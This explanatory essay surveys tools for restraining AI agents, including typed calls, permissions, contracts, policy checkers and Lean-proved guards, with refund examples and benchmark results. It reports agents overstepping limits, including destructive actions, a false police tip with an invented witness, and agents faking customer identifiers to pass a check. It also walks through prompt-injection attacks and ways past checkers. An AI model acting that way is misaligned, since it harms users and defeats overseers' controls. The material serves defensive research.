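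A useful rate of harm would count only the occasions when an agent could have caused it, but those are hard to identify. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of an Anthropic document about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, which would still allow up to 1,000 cases in ten million. In tests where the model had to continue from text supplied by the testers, it took destructive actions 18–25% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviour, but the gap also reflects how often the model had the opportunity to misbehave in each setting.

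Searches also find only what someone has thought to look for. The wide search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A reviewing model that tends to pass doubtful cases, as the judges of robot videos did, would make the record show fewer problems than there were. Outsiders sometimes notice problems first or independently, as when the operator of one of the link-shortening services reported Claude's use of it to Anthropic.

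Published accounts are also selective. Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details to protect their systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told reporters that it showed the need for independent verification. Accounts of successes are selective too. If the Bun port had failed in its first week, Sumner might not have written such a detailed account of it, including its 19 regressions, and his employer sells the model that did the work.

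Rare behaviours are also more likely to be found in evaluations than in customer use. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts is likely to turn up. A customer who gives an agent the same task once will probably never see it, and if it does happen, may have no transcript to search. The large share of cases from evaluations therefore doesn't show that agents behave worse during tests.

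Causes are the hardest part of an incident to establish afterward. The false tip required a model that would invent a witness, instructions that didn't mention forms, a live connection to a police website and no monitor to block the submission. Changing any one of these conditions might have prevented it. To find out how much the model's understanding of the consequences mattered, Anthropic would have to repeat the run on a copy of the site, changing only the information the model had about who reads the tips.

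## Tests of tools restricted by typed calls, contracts and permissions

Anthropic responded to the false police tip mainly by limiting what its agents could reach, which works no matter how poorly a model understands what a police form is for. Restricted tools go further. A developer gives the agent a short list of operations, and trusted code refuses everything else. An agent with a web browser can submit any form on the internet, but if its only tool takes an order and an amount and issues a refund, it can issue refunds, rightly or wrongly, and nothing else it writes has any effect outside the conversation. Ordinary code turns each accepted call into one operation, so the effect doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the words.

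### Fixing the form of a call

The refund tool's schema might require an order number and an amount in whole cents. Software can then reject a call with "about forty dollars" in the amount field. Constrained generation stops the model from producing such a call. Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the model is about to fill in the amount and gives 60% to "forty", 30% to "4" and 10% to "$". Only "4" can begin a whole number, so its probability becomes 100%. The model may then stop at 40, which is forty cents, or go on to 4000, which is forty dollars, since both are valid under the schema.

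The constraint helps most when a model knows what to call but gets the format wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports that Dream-7B, a small model, scored 63.9% on a test of tool calls when it always chose the most likely token. Its score fell to 22.3% when it sampled at random, and constrained generation recovered most of the loss.

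Restricting a model to valid tool names can't make it choose the right tool. In an experiment in *Brief Is Better* (2026), the constraint eliminated invented tool names, but the model still sometimes picked the wrong real tool. A constraint that allows only tool names can even create errors, because it forces a call when the customer has only said thank you. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that declining to call a tool is half of the job. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) has a chapter titled "Valid JSON Is Not a Correct Tool Call" (JSON is the usual format for such calls).

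### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions determine which valid calls may run. They are easy to write for a refund tool, since a shop can let the agent refund up to $100 and send larger amounts to a person, but much harder for a command line, whose schema is a single field that accepts any text. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the command-line tool description given to one coding agent lists "anything the command does" under side effects.

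That tool has a list of commands it refuses, such as those that delete whole folders or publish code, and a list it runs without asking, such as those that display files. Neither list includes the command for setting aside unsaved work, which one of the agents translating Bun used while sharing a folder with others. According to the description, the software doesn't track which files a command has changed.

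According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), working out what a command will do is harder than writing the rules, since even a "read-only" command can run another program. OpenCode, one of eleven coding agents compared in *Harness Engineering* (2026), parses the grammar of each command, so a user who approves one commit can approve all commits without approving every use of the same program. By default, though, it allows almost everything inside the project folder.

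The order in which software applies the rules matters too. Suppose a user forbids publishing code, but a settings file that teammates can edit allows every command that does so. If the software applies the permission first, the ban has no effect. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires bans to take priority over everything else, but reports that its own software doesn't yet do this.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses any command can touch, so nobody has to predict what a particular command will do. An agent without network access can't submit a police tip by any route, but it also can't download a program it needs or email a customer.

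### A contract for the refund tool

Schemas, permissions and sandboxes act before or during a call. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) adds a check on the result. The system keeps a record *S* of facts it treats as established, each with a name, a value and a type. Every tool has a contract, {*P*} tool {*Q*}. The precondition *P* must hold in *S* before the tool runs, and the postcondition *Q* must hold for the result before anything from it enters *S*.

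ToolGate's paper has no refund tool, but a contract for one might look like this, where *o* is the order, *a* the amount in cents and *r* the payment company's reply:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Precondition *P* | The logged-in customer placed order *o*, the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and 0 < *a* ≤ paid(*o*) − refunded(*o*) |
| Postcondition *Q* | *r* contains a refund number, names order *o* and amount *a*, and has the status "pending" or "succeeded" |
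| Update to *S* | Add *a* to refunded(*o*) and store the refund number and status |

For the $40 jacket, paid(*o*) is 4000 and refunded(*o*) is 0, so a request for 4000 passes. If the reply matches, refunded(*o*) becomes 4000. A second request then fails because nothing is left to refund. If an agent writes "your refund has been issued" without calling the tool, *S* doesn't change, and software can compare the sentence with *S* before the customer reads it.

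A request for forty cents also passes, since 40 is less than 4000. To catch it, the contract would have to require that *a* equal the price of the items in the parcel. A refund contract has to check the amount, as this one does, but ToolGate's formal definition lets *P* examine only *S*, and its published algorithm checks *P* before the model has filled in the amount.

ToolGate also uses preconditions to choose among tools. A ranking model gives each candidate a probability, and the software removes tools whose preconditions fail and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a refund, 0.3 for an exchange and 0.1 for looking up the order. If the refund's precondition fails, the exchange's probability rises to 0.75. The agent is then likely to attempt an exchange that the customer didn't ask for, unless the contract for exchanges requires the customer's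 consent.

A bigger problem arises when *Q* fails. ToolGate discards the result, leaves *S* as it was and tries another tool. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service correctly returns the temperature and "sunny" but omits the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the answer and asks a second service. Trying again is harmless for a weather query, but a refund may already be on its way when a garbled reply fails the check. Because refunded(*o*) is still 0, the precondition still holds, and a second payment tool could pay the customer again. A safer contract would record "refund requested" before the call and block further attempts until someone had found out what happened.

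### What the contracts added

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four language models on two benchmarks. On ToolBench, which draws on more than 16,000 online services, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate completed 85.5% to 93.0% of tasks across three groups. The best rival method, ToolChain*, completed 82.8% to 90.5%.

The gains look larger on MCP-Universe, whose tasks use live services, but the numbers of tasks are small. ToolGate solved 15 of the 33 tasks on managing code repositories (45.5%), and ToolChain* solved 13 (39.4%). In financial analysis, ToolGate solved 36 of 40 tasks and ToolChain* solved 34.

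Removing parts of the system gives clearer evidence that the contracts matter. The table shows GPT-5.2's average success rate over the three kinds of MCP-Universe task tested.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0 |
| Without preconditions | 52.5 |
| Without postconditions | 46.2 |
| Without either | 37.6 |
| ToolChain* | 51.5 |

Across MCP-Universe, the contracts rejected 29.4% of attempted calls. Preconditions accounted for 17.6 percentage points, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier. Postconditions accounted for the other 11.8 points, about half of them because the result was empty. Rejecting empty results makes sense when an agent is searching for videos, but it would be a mistake when the agent is checking whether an order has earlier refunds, because an empty list is usually the right answer.

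These benchmarks measure completed tasks rather than harm prevented. The contracts printed in the paper mainly check that the expected fields are present and have the right types, so a weather service that reported 72 degrees during a snowstorm would pass. Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run is safe if the contracts are sound, but they define a safe step as little more than one in which *S* changes only after a result passes its check.

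### Rules about what came before

Many rules depend on earlier events. An email may be harmless if it summarises a public document and harmful if it contains a confidential one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, February 2026) presents FORGE, which records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for if-then rules about stored facts.

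One of their rules protects against untrusted text that steers an agent, such as instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document. It denies an action *a* if

ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label stays with the text through any number of steps. The label for secrets spreads the same way. The rule blocks the email whether or not the model detected the hidden instructions.

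Rules can also require a particular order of events. In one demonstration, FORGE let a coding agent publish its changes only if a security scan had passed after its most recent edits. The agent wrote a search feature that passed its ordinary tests but had a security flaw. When FORGE blocked publication, the agent ran the scan, found the flaw, repaired the code and published it.

Palumbo and colleagues also translated a simulated shop's written rules into several dozen Datalog rules. Under these rules, refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The agent needs the customer's confirmation before changing an order, and can't change the order again after a return or exchange is completed. In 1,368 conversations, FORGE blocked 153 calls, including 24 because of where a refund would go. The agents still completed the task in 108 of the 131 conversations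 with a blocked call.

Average success rose from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop test and from 74.7% to 81.5% in a similar airline test. The rules helped because FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, which lets the agent correct itself. Restricting an agent therefore doesn't always make it complete fewer tasks, at least where breaking a rule would itself have spoiled the result.

FORGE can guarantee only what its rules express. In the airline test, any confirmation the customer gave earlier in the conversation counts, whichever booking it was for, so agreeing to change one booking could authorise cancelling another. The guarantee also assumes that every consequential action passes through FORGE and that the recorded facts are accurate.

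### Checking recordings that lack the facts

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues examined how much such rules can achieve with the records from existing tests. They replayed recorded tool calls through MonPoly, a program that checks rules about data and time, without running any agents. Their five general rules required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out and operating devices.

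The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in recordings from AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle untrusted text, and 71.8% of the attacks in a second collection, STAC. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, which is close to flagging everything.

The problem came from AgentDojo's recordings, not the logic. They contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more. The rule "flag a payment without an approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a simple list of keywords would have done as well. In τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the user keeps talking, 52.5% of the recorded conversations contain permission before the agent changes anything.

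A more specific rule flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared earlier in the account's records. This reduced false alarms on payments from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rule accepted names from text that outsiders could write, and when the researchers planted such text, it stopped flagging 94% of the payments it had caught. They changed the rule to accept names only from the results of lookups the agent had actually made, and the planted text no longer worked. Both versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so a test without an adversary could not have shown which was better.

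Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of runtime checking depends as much on what the recording contains as on what the rule language can express. For example, a shop could not enforce "refund only within 30 days of delivery" if its records had no dates. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the information, any approval, and the state before and after. Because they only replayed recordings, they couldn't measure how an agent would respond to being blocked or how many tasks it would then fail.

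### Safety gained and tasks lost

AgentDojo allows a direct comparison of a defense's protection and its drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times each with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
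|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| A model picks the allowed tools for each task | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE, with strict limits once the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| FORGE, with rules about the origin of each action and its details | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

The rules about origins reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.2 percentage points and the completion rate of ordinary tasks by 21.2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, 100,000 sessions would include 100 attacks. The rules would stop about 13 that would otherwise succeed and lose about 21,000 ordinary tasks, or roughly 1,600 for each attack stopped. That loss is too high for an agent that suggests restaurants but could be acceptable for one that controls a company's bank account. Letting a model pick the allowed tools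 gave most of the protection and lost half as many ordinary tasks, but it offers no guarantee, since an attack can misuse a permitted tool.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, report a much worse trade-off. They added a checker to agents based on two small models (9 and 20 billion parameters) and tested them on τ-bench. According to the abstract, the checker intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, although the introduction gives the figure as a share of conversations. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. They often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and they rarely recovered after a refusal.

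That result is weak evidence about strict checkers, because the checker was the same small model with different instructions, and after three refusals in a turn the software let the next action through. FORGE's checker was ordinary code that applied fixed rules, and its agents, which used far stronger models, completed most of the conversations in which it refused something. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) rate the certainty of the low safe-success finding as very low because it rests on a single study.

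Their review identifies writing the rules as a different bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A checker will reliably enforce a rule even if it has been mistranslated.

### What a definite effect leaves open

If a programmer renamed the refund tool "x17" throughout the system, the same calls would still pay the same customers. The code behind the name makes the payment, so the payment is no evidence that the model's word "refund" refers to refunds. Refusing a call doesn't connect the word to refunds either, because the refusal leaves the model's parameters unchanged and reaches the model only as more text, which Floridi and colleagues would call "still content".

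To write a contract, someone must also list the relevant objects and effects in advance. Suppose the shop adds the rule that a refund must equal the price of the returned items. When a customer sends back only the jacket of a two-piece suit, the system has no price for the jacket alone, so the precondition fails. The shop can pass the case to a person, which is safe but means the agent can't handle unforeseen cases itself. Or it can let the agent choose any amount up to the full price, which lets the agent handle such cases but also allows errors such as a forty-cent refund. Agents doing work like translating half a million lines of code need a command line, so restricting them to a short list of narrow tools is hardly practical.

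Finally, tools can return false information. The refund contract relies on the warehouse's record that it scanned the parcel, but an empty box can be scanned too. The adapter, which is the code that reads the warehouse's database and reports the scan to the checker, may work perfectly and still pass on a misleading entry. A computer-checked proof about the checker would not prevent this. The postcondition has a similar weakness because it tests the payment company's reply only against the agent's own request. To catch these errors, the shop needs a second, independent source. For example, weighing each parcel on arrival would expose most empty boxes.

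## Proofs about tool interfaces and what they leave unproved

A developer can test the refund contract on thousands of sequences of calls, but customers and agents may still produce one that nobody tried. A proof covers every sequence. The contract allows a refund of *a* only if 0 < *a* ≤ paid − refunded, and then adds *a* to the refunded total. Two steps show that the shop can never record more in refunds than the customer paid:

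1. Before the first refund, the refunded total is 0, which is no more than the customer paid.
2. If the total is no more than the customer paid before a refund, the same is true afterwards, because *a* is at most the difference.

Each refund preserves the inequality, so it holds after any number of them.

In formal verification, a computer usually checks arguments like this. Lean 4, for example, is a programming language and a proof checker. A developer writes the contract as a program, states a claim about it and supplies a proof. A small piece of trusted code, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no errors, the claim is true of the program as written. Someone still has to decide whether the claim is the right one, which requires reading the claim but not the proof.

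The kernel works only with the shapes of symbols, so it resembles the programs Harnad wrote about more closely than a language model does. The proof doesn't depend on "refunded" standing for money. If a programmer connected that variable to the wrong column of the shop's database, the proof would still be valid and the shop could still pay the customer twice.

### A proof about the checker

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used Lean to write a checker for tool calls and prove that it applies its rules correctly. In one example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has planted a note in a tool's output. The note claims that the customer has already approved and tells the agent to send the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Without a guard, the agent follows the note.

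With LeanGuard, an adapter looks up the facts that the rules need, such as who placed the order and which payment methods are on the account, before the call reaches the shop's tool. It takes no facts from the agent's text or text in a tool's output, so the planted note can't count as approval. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the gift card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, and LeanGuard accepts the call once the customer has confirmed the right details.

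A rule set can contain permits, which place a call in an allowed class, requirements, which state conditions the call must meet, and prohibitions. LeanGuard decides by the formula

allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ *E*,

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". So at least one permit *p* must hold, every requirement *r* must hold and no prohibition *f* may apply. *E* is true if the checker evaluated all of these without an error.

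The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule prohibits refunds to accounts marked as fraudulent, and for one account that field is blank. A checker that reads the blank as "not fraudulent" would allow the refund, but LeanGuard treats it as an error and refuses.

Rules can also refer to the past. ONCE means something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means a condition held at the last relevant event, and SINCE means a condition has held continuously from some earlier event. A shop can therefore require the agent to have looked up an order before changing it.

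The program that evaluates these rules could have a bug. To exclude this, Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of the rules separately in temporal logic. They then proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the program returns "true" exactly when the rule holds under that definition. By the resulting soundness theorem, whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the formula.

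If two assumptions hold, this theorem guarantees that the agent can't make a change the rules deny. The adapter's facts must match the real state of the database, and every call with consequences must pass through LeanGuard. FORGE needs the same two assumptions, and Lean proves neither. An agent that also had a command line and the database password could bypass LeanGuard, which would break the second assumption even though the theorem would still be true.

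LeanGuard also avoids the double payment that ToolGate's contracts allowed. It records a reservation before the tool runs and keeps it if the outcome is unknown, so a garbled reply from the payment company doesn't lead to a second attempt.

### Thirty-three forbidden calls

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's written instructions and people corrected them, which produced 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. In 1,390 unguarded conversations, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke a rule and changed the stored data, while no such call ran with LeanGuard. The true number without LeanGuard may be higher, because the recordings don't show whether customers had consented.

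The count of zero violations was guaranteed, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it allows and the researchers counted violations with the same rules. For a more independent measure, a language model judged the conversations against the original written instructions. It found a violation in 9.7% of unguarded conversations and in 6.5% of those where LeanGuard explained its refusals. An audit of the remaining cases found that some were mistakes by the judge. In others, the agent had broken an instruction that nobody had turned into a formal rule, or LeanGuard had relied on an incorrect record of the customer's consent.

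Overall, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With LeanGuard, completion rose slightly on airline and telecom tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% on retail tasks, which are the most similar to refunding a jacket. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's instructions, which may explain part of that fall.

A second test, DTap, measures how agents respond to attacks. Here LeanGuard let agents read a customer's records and public data but not change anything. The table shows percentages without and with LeanGuard for all seven areas tested and for three separately.

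| Area | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1 → 12.5 | 57.9 → 5.9 |
| Telecom | 75.1 → 75.3 | 55.1 → 2.4 |
| Finance | 86.7 → 0.0 | 35.6 → 0.0 |
| Medical | 45.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 14.2 |

The telecom result is the most encouraging, because those tasks rarely require changing data and the agents lost nothing. In finance, LeanGuard stopped every attack, but the agents also failed every ordinary task. About half of the ordinary tasks lost across all areas were medical ones in which LeanGuard refused to register the patient. The overall figures therefore mostly show the effect of denying an agent permission to change anything, which doesn't require a proof.

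LeanGuard also blocked calls whose effects it couldn't determine, including 2,728 general operating-system commands. Like other restricted tools, it therefore doesn't suit agents that need a command line.

In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no action that changed data. The harm came from what the agents wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. The success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2% among customer-service and travel attacks that targeted only the agent's reply.

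The researchers also had Lean search for a permitted version of each refused call. Lean found and proved an acceptable change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. Such a proof shows that the rules permit the new call, but the refund could still fail if the original method was a card the customer has since closed. The search ran on recordings, so no agent has yet received one of these corrections.

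### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) examines a different danger, that a shop unknowingly breaks something when it changes its rules. In its example, an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the software checks the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, though the original rules allowed it to delete both. It can instead delete A a second time, which the original rules forbade.

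When a tool interface's rules change, Agenra uses Lean to check that every sequence of calls allowed under the old rules is still allowed under the new ones. The researchers wrote 51 changes to test it, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change isn't necessarily safe. In an application that emails a report, raising the send limit preserved every old sequence but also allowed a second email.

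Lean also checks the agent's calls as they happen. In the report application, an agent must remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and email her the redacted report once. The table compares what the proofs cover with what the application's developers must get right.

| What the proofs cover | What people must trust |
|---|---|
| Each declared effect of a call is within the permitted limits | The tool has no undeclared effects |
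| The email's text came from the step that removes private fields | That step really removes them |
| The address matches the one in the chosen directory | The directory has Alice's real address |
| An approval covers one exact call and works once | The reviewer made a good decision |

The software that translates the rules and passes calls to the tools is written in Python and has no such proofs. The proofs would not reveal whether it ran a different call from the one Lean had checked. When the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, Agenra let the tool make an undeclared deletion.

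Missing rules are harder to notice. The first version of the report policy required only that information sent to Alice be public, so an agent could send her public text written by an attacker. Shivakumar and colleagues then required the text to come from the step that removes private fields, but an agent could still run the attacker's text through that step and send the result. A third rule, about where the step's input came from, blocks this. The proofs about how Agenra enforces its rules were valid throughout, but they could not show that a rule was missing.

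In trials with an early version of the policy, attacks made an unguarded Qwen model send the private report in 15 of 20 attempts. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simple handwritten guard without proofs, so the trials don't show that the proofs made the agent safer. Proofs are more likely to matter for rare sequences, which twenty attempts are unlikely to include.

### Adding a model of the world

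LeanGuard and Agenra decide whether a call may run. To prove something about what happens after it runs, a developer needs a mathematical description of the environment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs would change the world, including how uncertain those predictions are.
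- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For refunds, the world model would have to include the payment company and the customer's bank. The specification might be that at most 1 in 1,000 customers who return goods are still without their money after 30 days. The verifier would have to prove from the agent's program and the world model that this limit holds.

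Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part. The weakest world models are networks that have learned to simulate the world but that nobody can inspect. Causal models checked by human experts rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank near the top. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for human users or an economy.

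The proposal is strongest where the "world" is itself software. One of its examples is translating a program into another programming language and proving that both versions behave the same way. When Claude translated Bun, the released program stopped adding a file to a list, an error that more than a million checks had missed. A proof covering the released version could have exposed the error, because both programs are formal objects that mathematics can describe completely.

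For the physical and social world, the proposal is still mostly a research programme. ARIA, a British government research agency where Dalrymple worked, started the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the proposal. ARIA (2024) announced three technical areas and an initial £3.5 million for the first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the thinking behind the programme has evolved since early 2024. In its *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals, ARIA expects to fund only a small number of further projects through that route.

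*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that a model that predicts well is not enough for safety, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

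### World models written as code

A language model can write a world model as a program, which people can then inspect. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) did this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* for small worlds, such as a software team with a backlog of work and a number of bugs. The program takes the current state and an action and computes the next state.

Such a program doesn't accumulate errors the way a step-by-step predictor does. In the researchers' tests, the programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step was right in none.

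"Verified" has a weaker meaning in Schwoebel and colleagues' work than in LeanGuard. They accept a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking certain declared conditions. They can also ask a second language model to criticise it. These checks test the program but don't prove that it follows the world's rules. When a small, 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch.

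A shop could make the same mistake with a model of refunds. If the only declared condition is that refunds never exceed payments, a program in which every transfer arrives the next day would pass. An agent that planned with that program would have no reason to check whether a bank had returned the money.

Schwoebel and colleagues use their worlds mainly to train language models. A model trained on 128 worlds with correct answers solved 40% of tasks in 60 new worlds, compared with 6% when the researchers corrupted the training answers. Exact answers therefore matter a great deal, but they are exact only relative to the program. The researchers acknowledge that a world with subtly wrong rules is "a confidently-wrong teacher". They write that their method moves the gap between model and world to the specification and perception, which they identify with the boundary of symbol grounding.

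### A planner that can answer "unknown"

A robot's camera rarely reveals everything a safety rule depends on. A planner that makes the closed-world assumption treats any fact missing from its records as false, so it may put a metal bowl in the microwave if its records don't list the bowl as metal. Under the open-world assumption, the planner treats missing facts as unknown.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, built a household planner on the open-world assumption. A language model generates a plan, and a logic program checks it against safety rules and a description of the room. If the plan is unsafe, the program returns the reason, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal. If a needed fact is missing, the program prompts the user for it. The robot receives only plans that pass the check.

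The researchers tested the planner on simulated household tasks. They varied the checker's rules, using rules from safety documents, hand-written rules or both.

| Version | Plans with a hazardous action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9 | 56.8 |
| Language model given the rules as text | 0.9 | 70.5 |
| Checker with rules from documents | 11.0 | 57.8 |
| Checker with hand-written rules | 1.0 | 70.4 |
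| Checker with both | 0.0 | 77.3 |

When its rules were incomplete, the logic program let through almost as many hazards as occurred with no checker. Giving the language model the rules as text removed most of the hazards without any formal checking, so access to the rules accounted for much of the improvement.

These results also depended on a hand-checked description of each room. The system's own vision was 76.3% accurate. When the researchers put contradictions into the description, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, or marked a property as unknown, the planner always stopped and requested clarification. But an ordinary mistake may not produce a contradiction. If the vision system records a metal pot as ceramic, nothing prompts the logic program to request clarification, and if it overlooks a bottle of bleach, the program can't take the bleach into account.

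The open-world assumption therefore solves only part of the problem of working in an open world. It lets the planner detect when it lacks information that a rule requires, but it can't supply a rule that nobody thought to write. For example, if no rule mentions batteries, a plan to microwave one will pass.

### Mistaking the moon for missiles

In October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used the incident in 1985 to argue that a proof of correctness can't show that a program will do the right thing. His argument can be set out as follows:

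1. A proof relates a program to a specification, and both are formal objects.
2. The specification describes the world through a model, which always leaves things out.
3. No proof about the program and the model can establish how well the model fits the world.
4. The machine nevertheless acts in the world itself, including the parts that the model leaves out.

A proof that the radar's software correctly classified every object in its model would not have helped if the model had no moon.

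The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof about a program also leaves the behavior of the hardware unproved. The proof applies to the program as an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. Only observation can show whether a particular chip behaves as described. Many computer scientists responded angrily, and some objected that nobody had claimed otherwise. But the point has practical consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

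The gap between a model and the real program exists even in small cases. Shivakumar and colleagues used Agenra to certify a real change that raised an app-building program's limit on free messages from five to ten. When they ran the program's own code, they found that it restored a user's allowance after a failed message and reset the limit after a time, neither of which their model did. The certificate was correct about the model, and they limited their claim to successful messages within one period.

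Proofs can still be useful despite these limits. Engineers calculate the strength of a bridge from models that simplify steel and wind. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. Better theory was only one reason for the improvement, but the example shows that people can rely on inexact models if they know how large the errors may be.

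### Working with an imperfect model

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making the world model cautious. Let *W* be the set of ways the world could behave and *M* the set the model allows. If *W* ⊆ *M*, and the system is safe under every behaviour in *M*, it is safe in the world. The model can therefore be inaccurate, as long as it errs only by including too much. For example, a model of a person near a robot could allow every movement the person might make instead of predicting one.

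Caution also reduces what a developer can prove. A cautious model of refunds has to allow for the possibility that a bank returns any payment, so nobody can prove from it that the customer will receive the money. The condition *W* ⊆ *M* is also a claim about the world, and a cautious model may not satisfy it. For example, the radar's designers could have cautiously modeled every kind of missile and still left out the moon.

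Another approach is to measure how often the model is wrong and allow for it. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from experience, which may not match what the agent does next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate as the robot works and marking such a route as uncertified, but the paper only sets out a research direction and doesn't test the proposal.

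A system can also check whether its assumptions still hold while it runs. A self-driving car whose safety proof assumes clear weather might have sensors that detect fog and a simpler backup system that stops the car. A shop could suspend automatic refunds when banks return more payments than its model allows. Monitoring works if it detects the change in time and a safe fallback exists. It can't recover money already sent to the wrong person or detect a change that nobody chose to measure.

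Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a guarantee of safety has to cover every plan it might choose.

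### An approved refund that still goes wrong

Suppose the shop wants to prove that it never records a refund without the customer's approval. Each approval names an order, an amount and a payment method, and can be used only once. The proof again starts with the empty history, which satisfies the rule because it contains no refunds. If a history satisfies the rule, it still does after a refund is added, because the checker allows a refund only when a matching unused approval exists. It also still does after any other event, because no other event creates a refund. The rule therefore holds for every history, whatever the agent writes.

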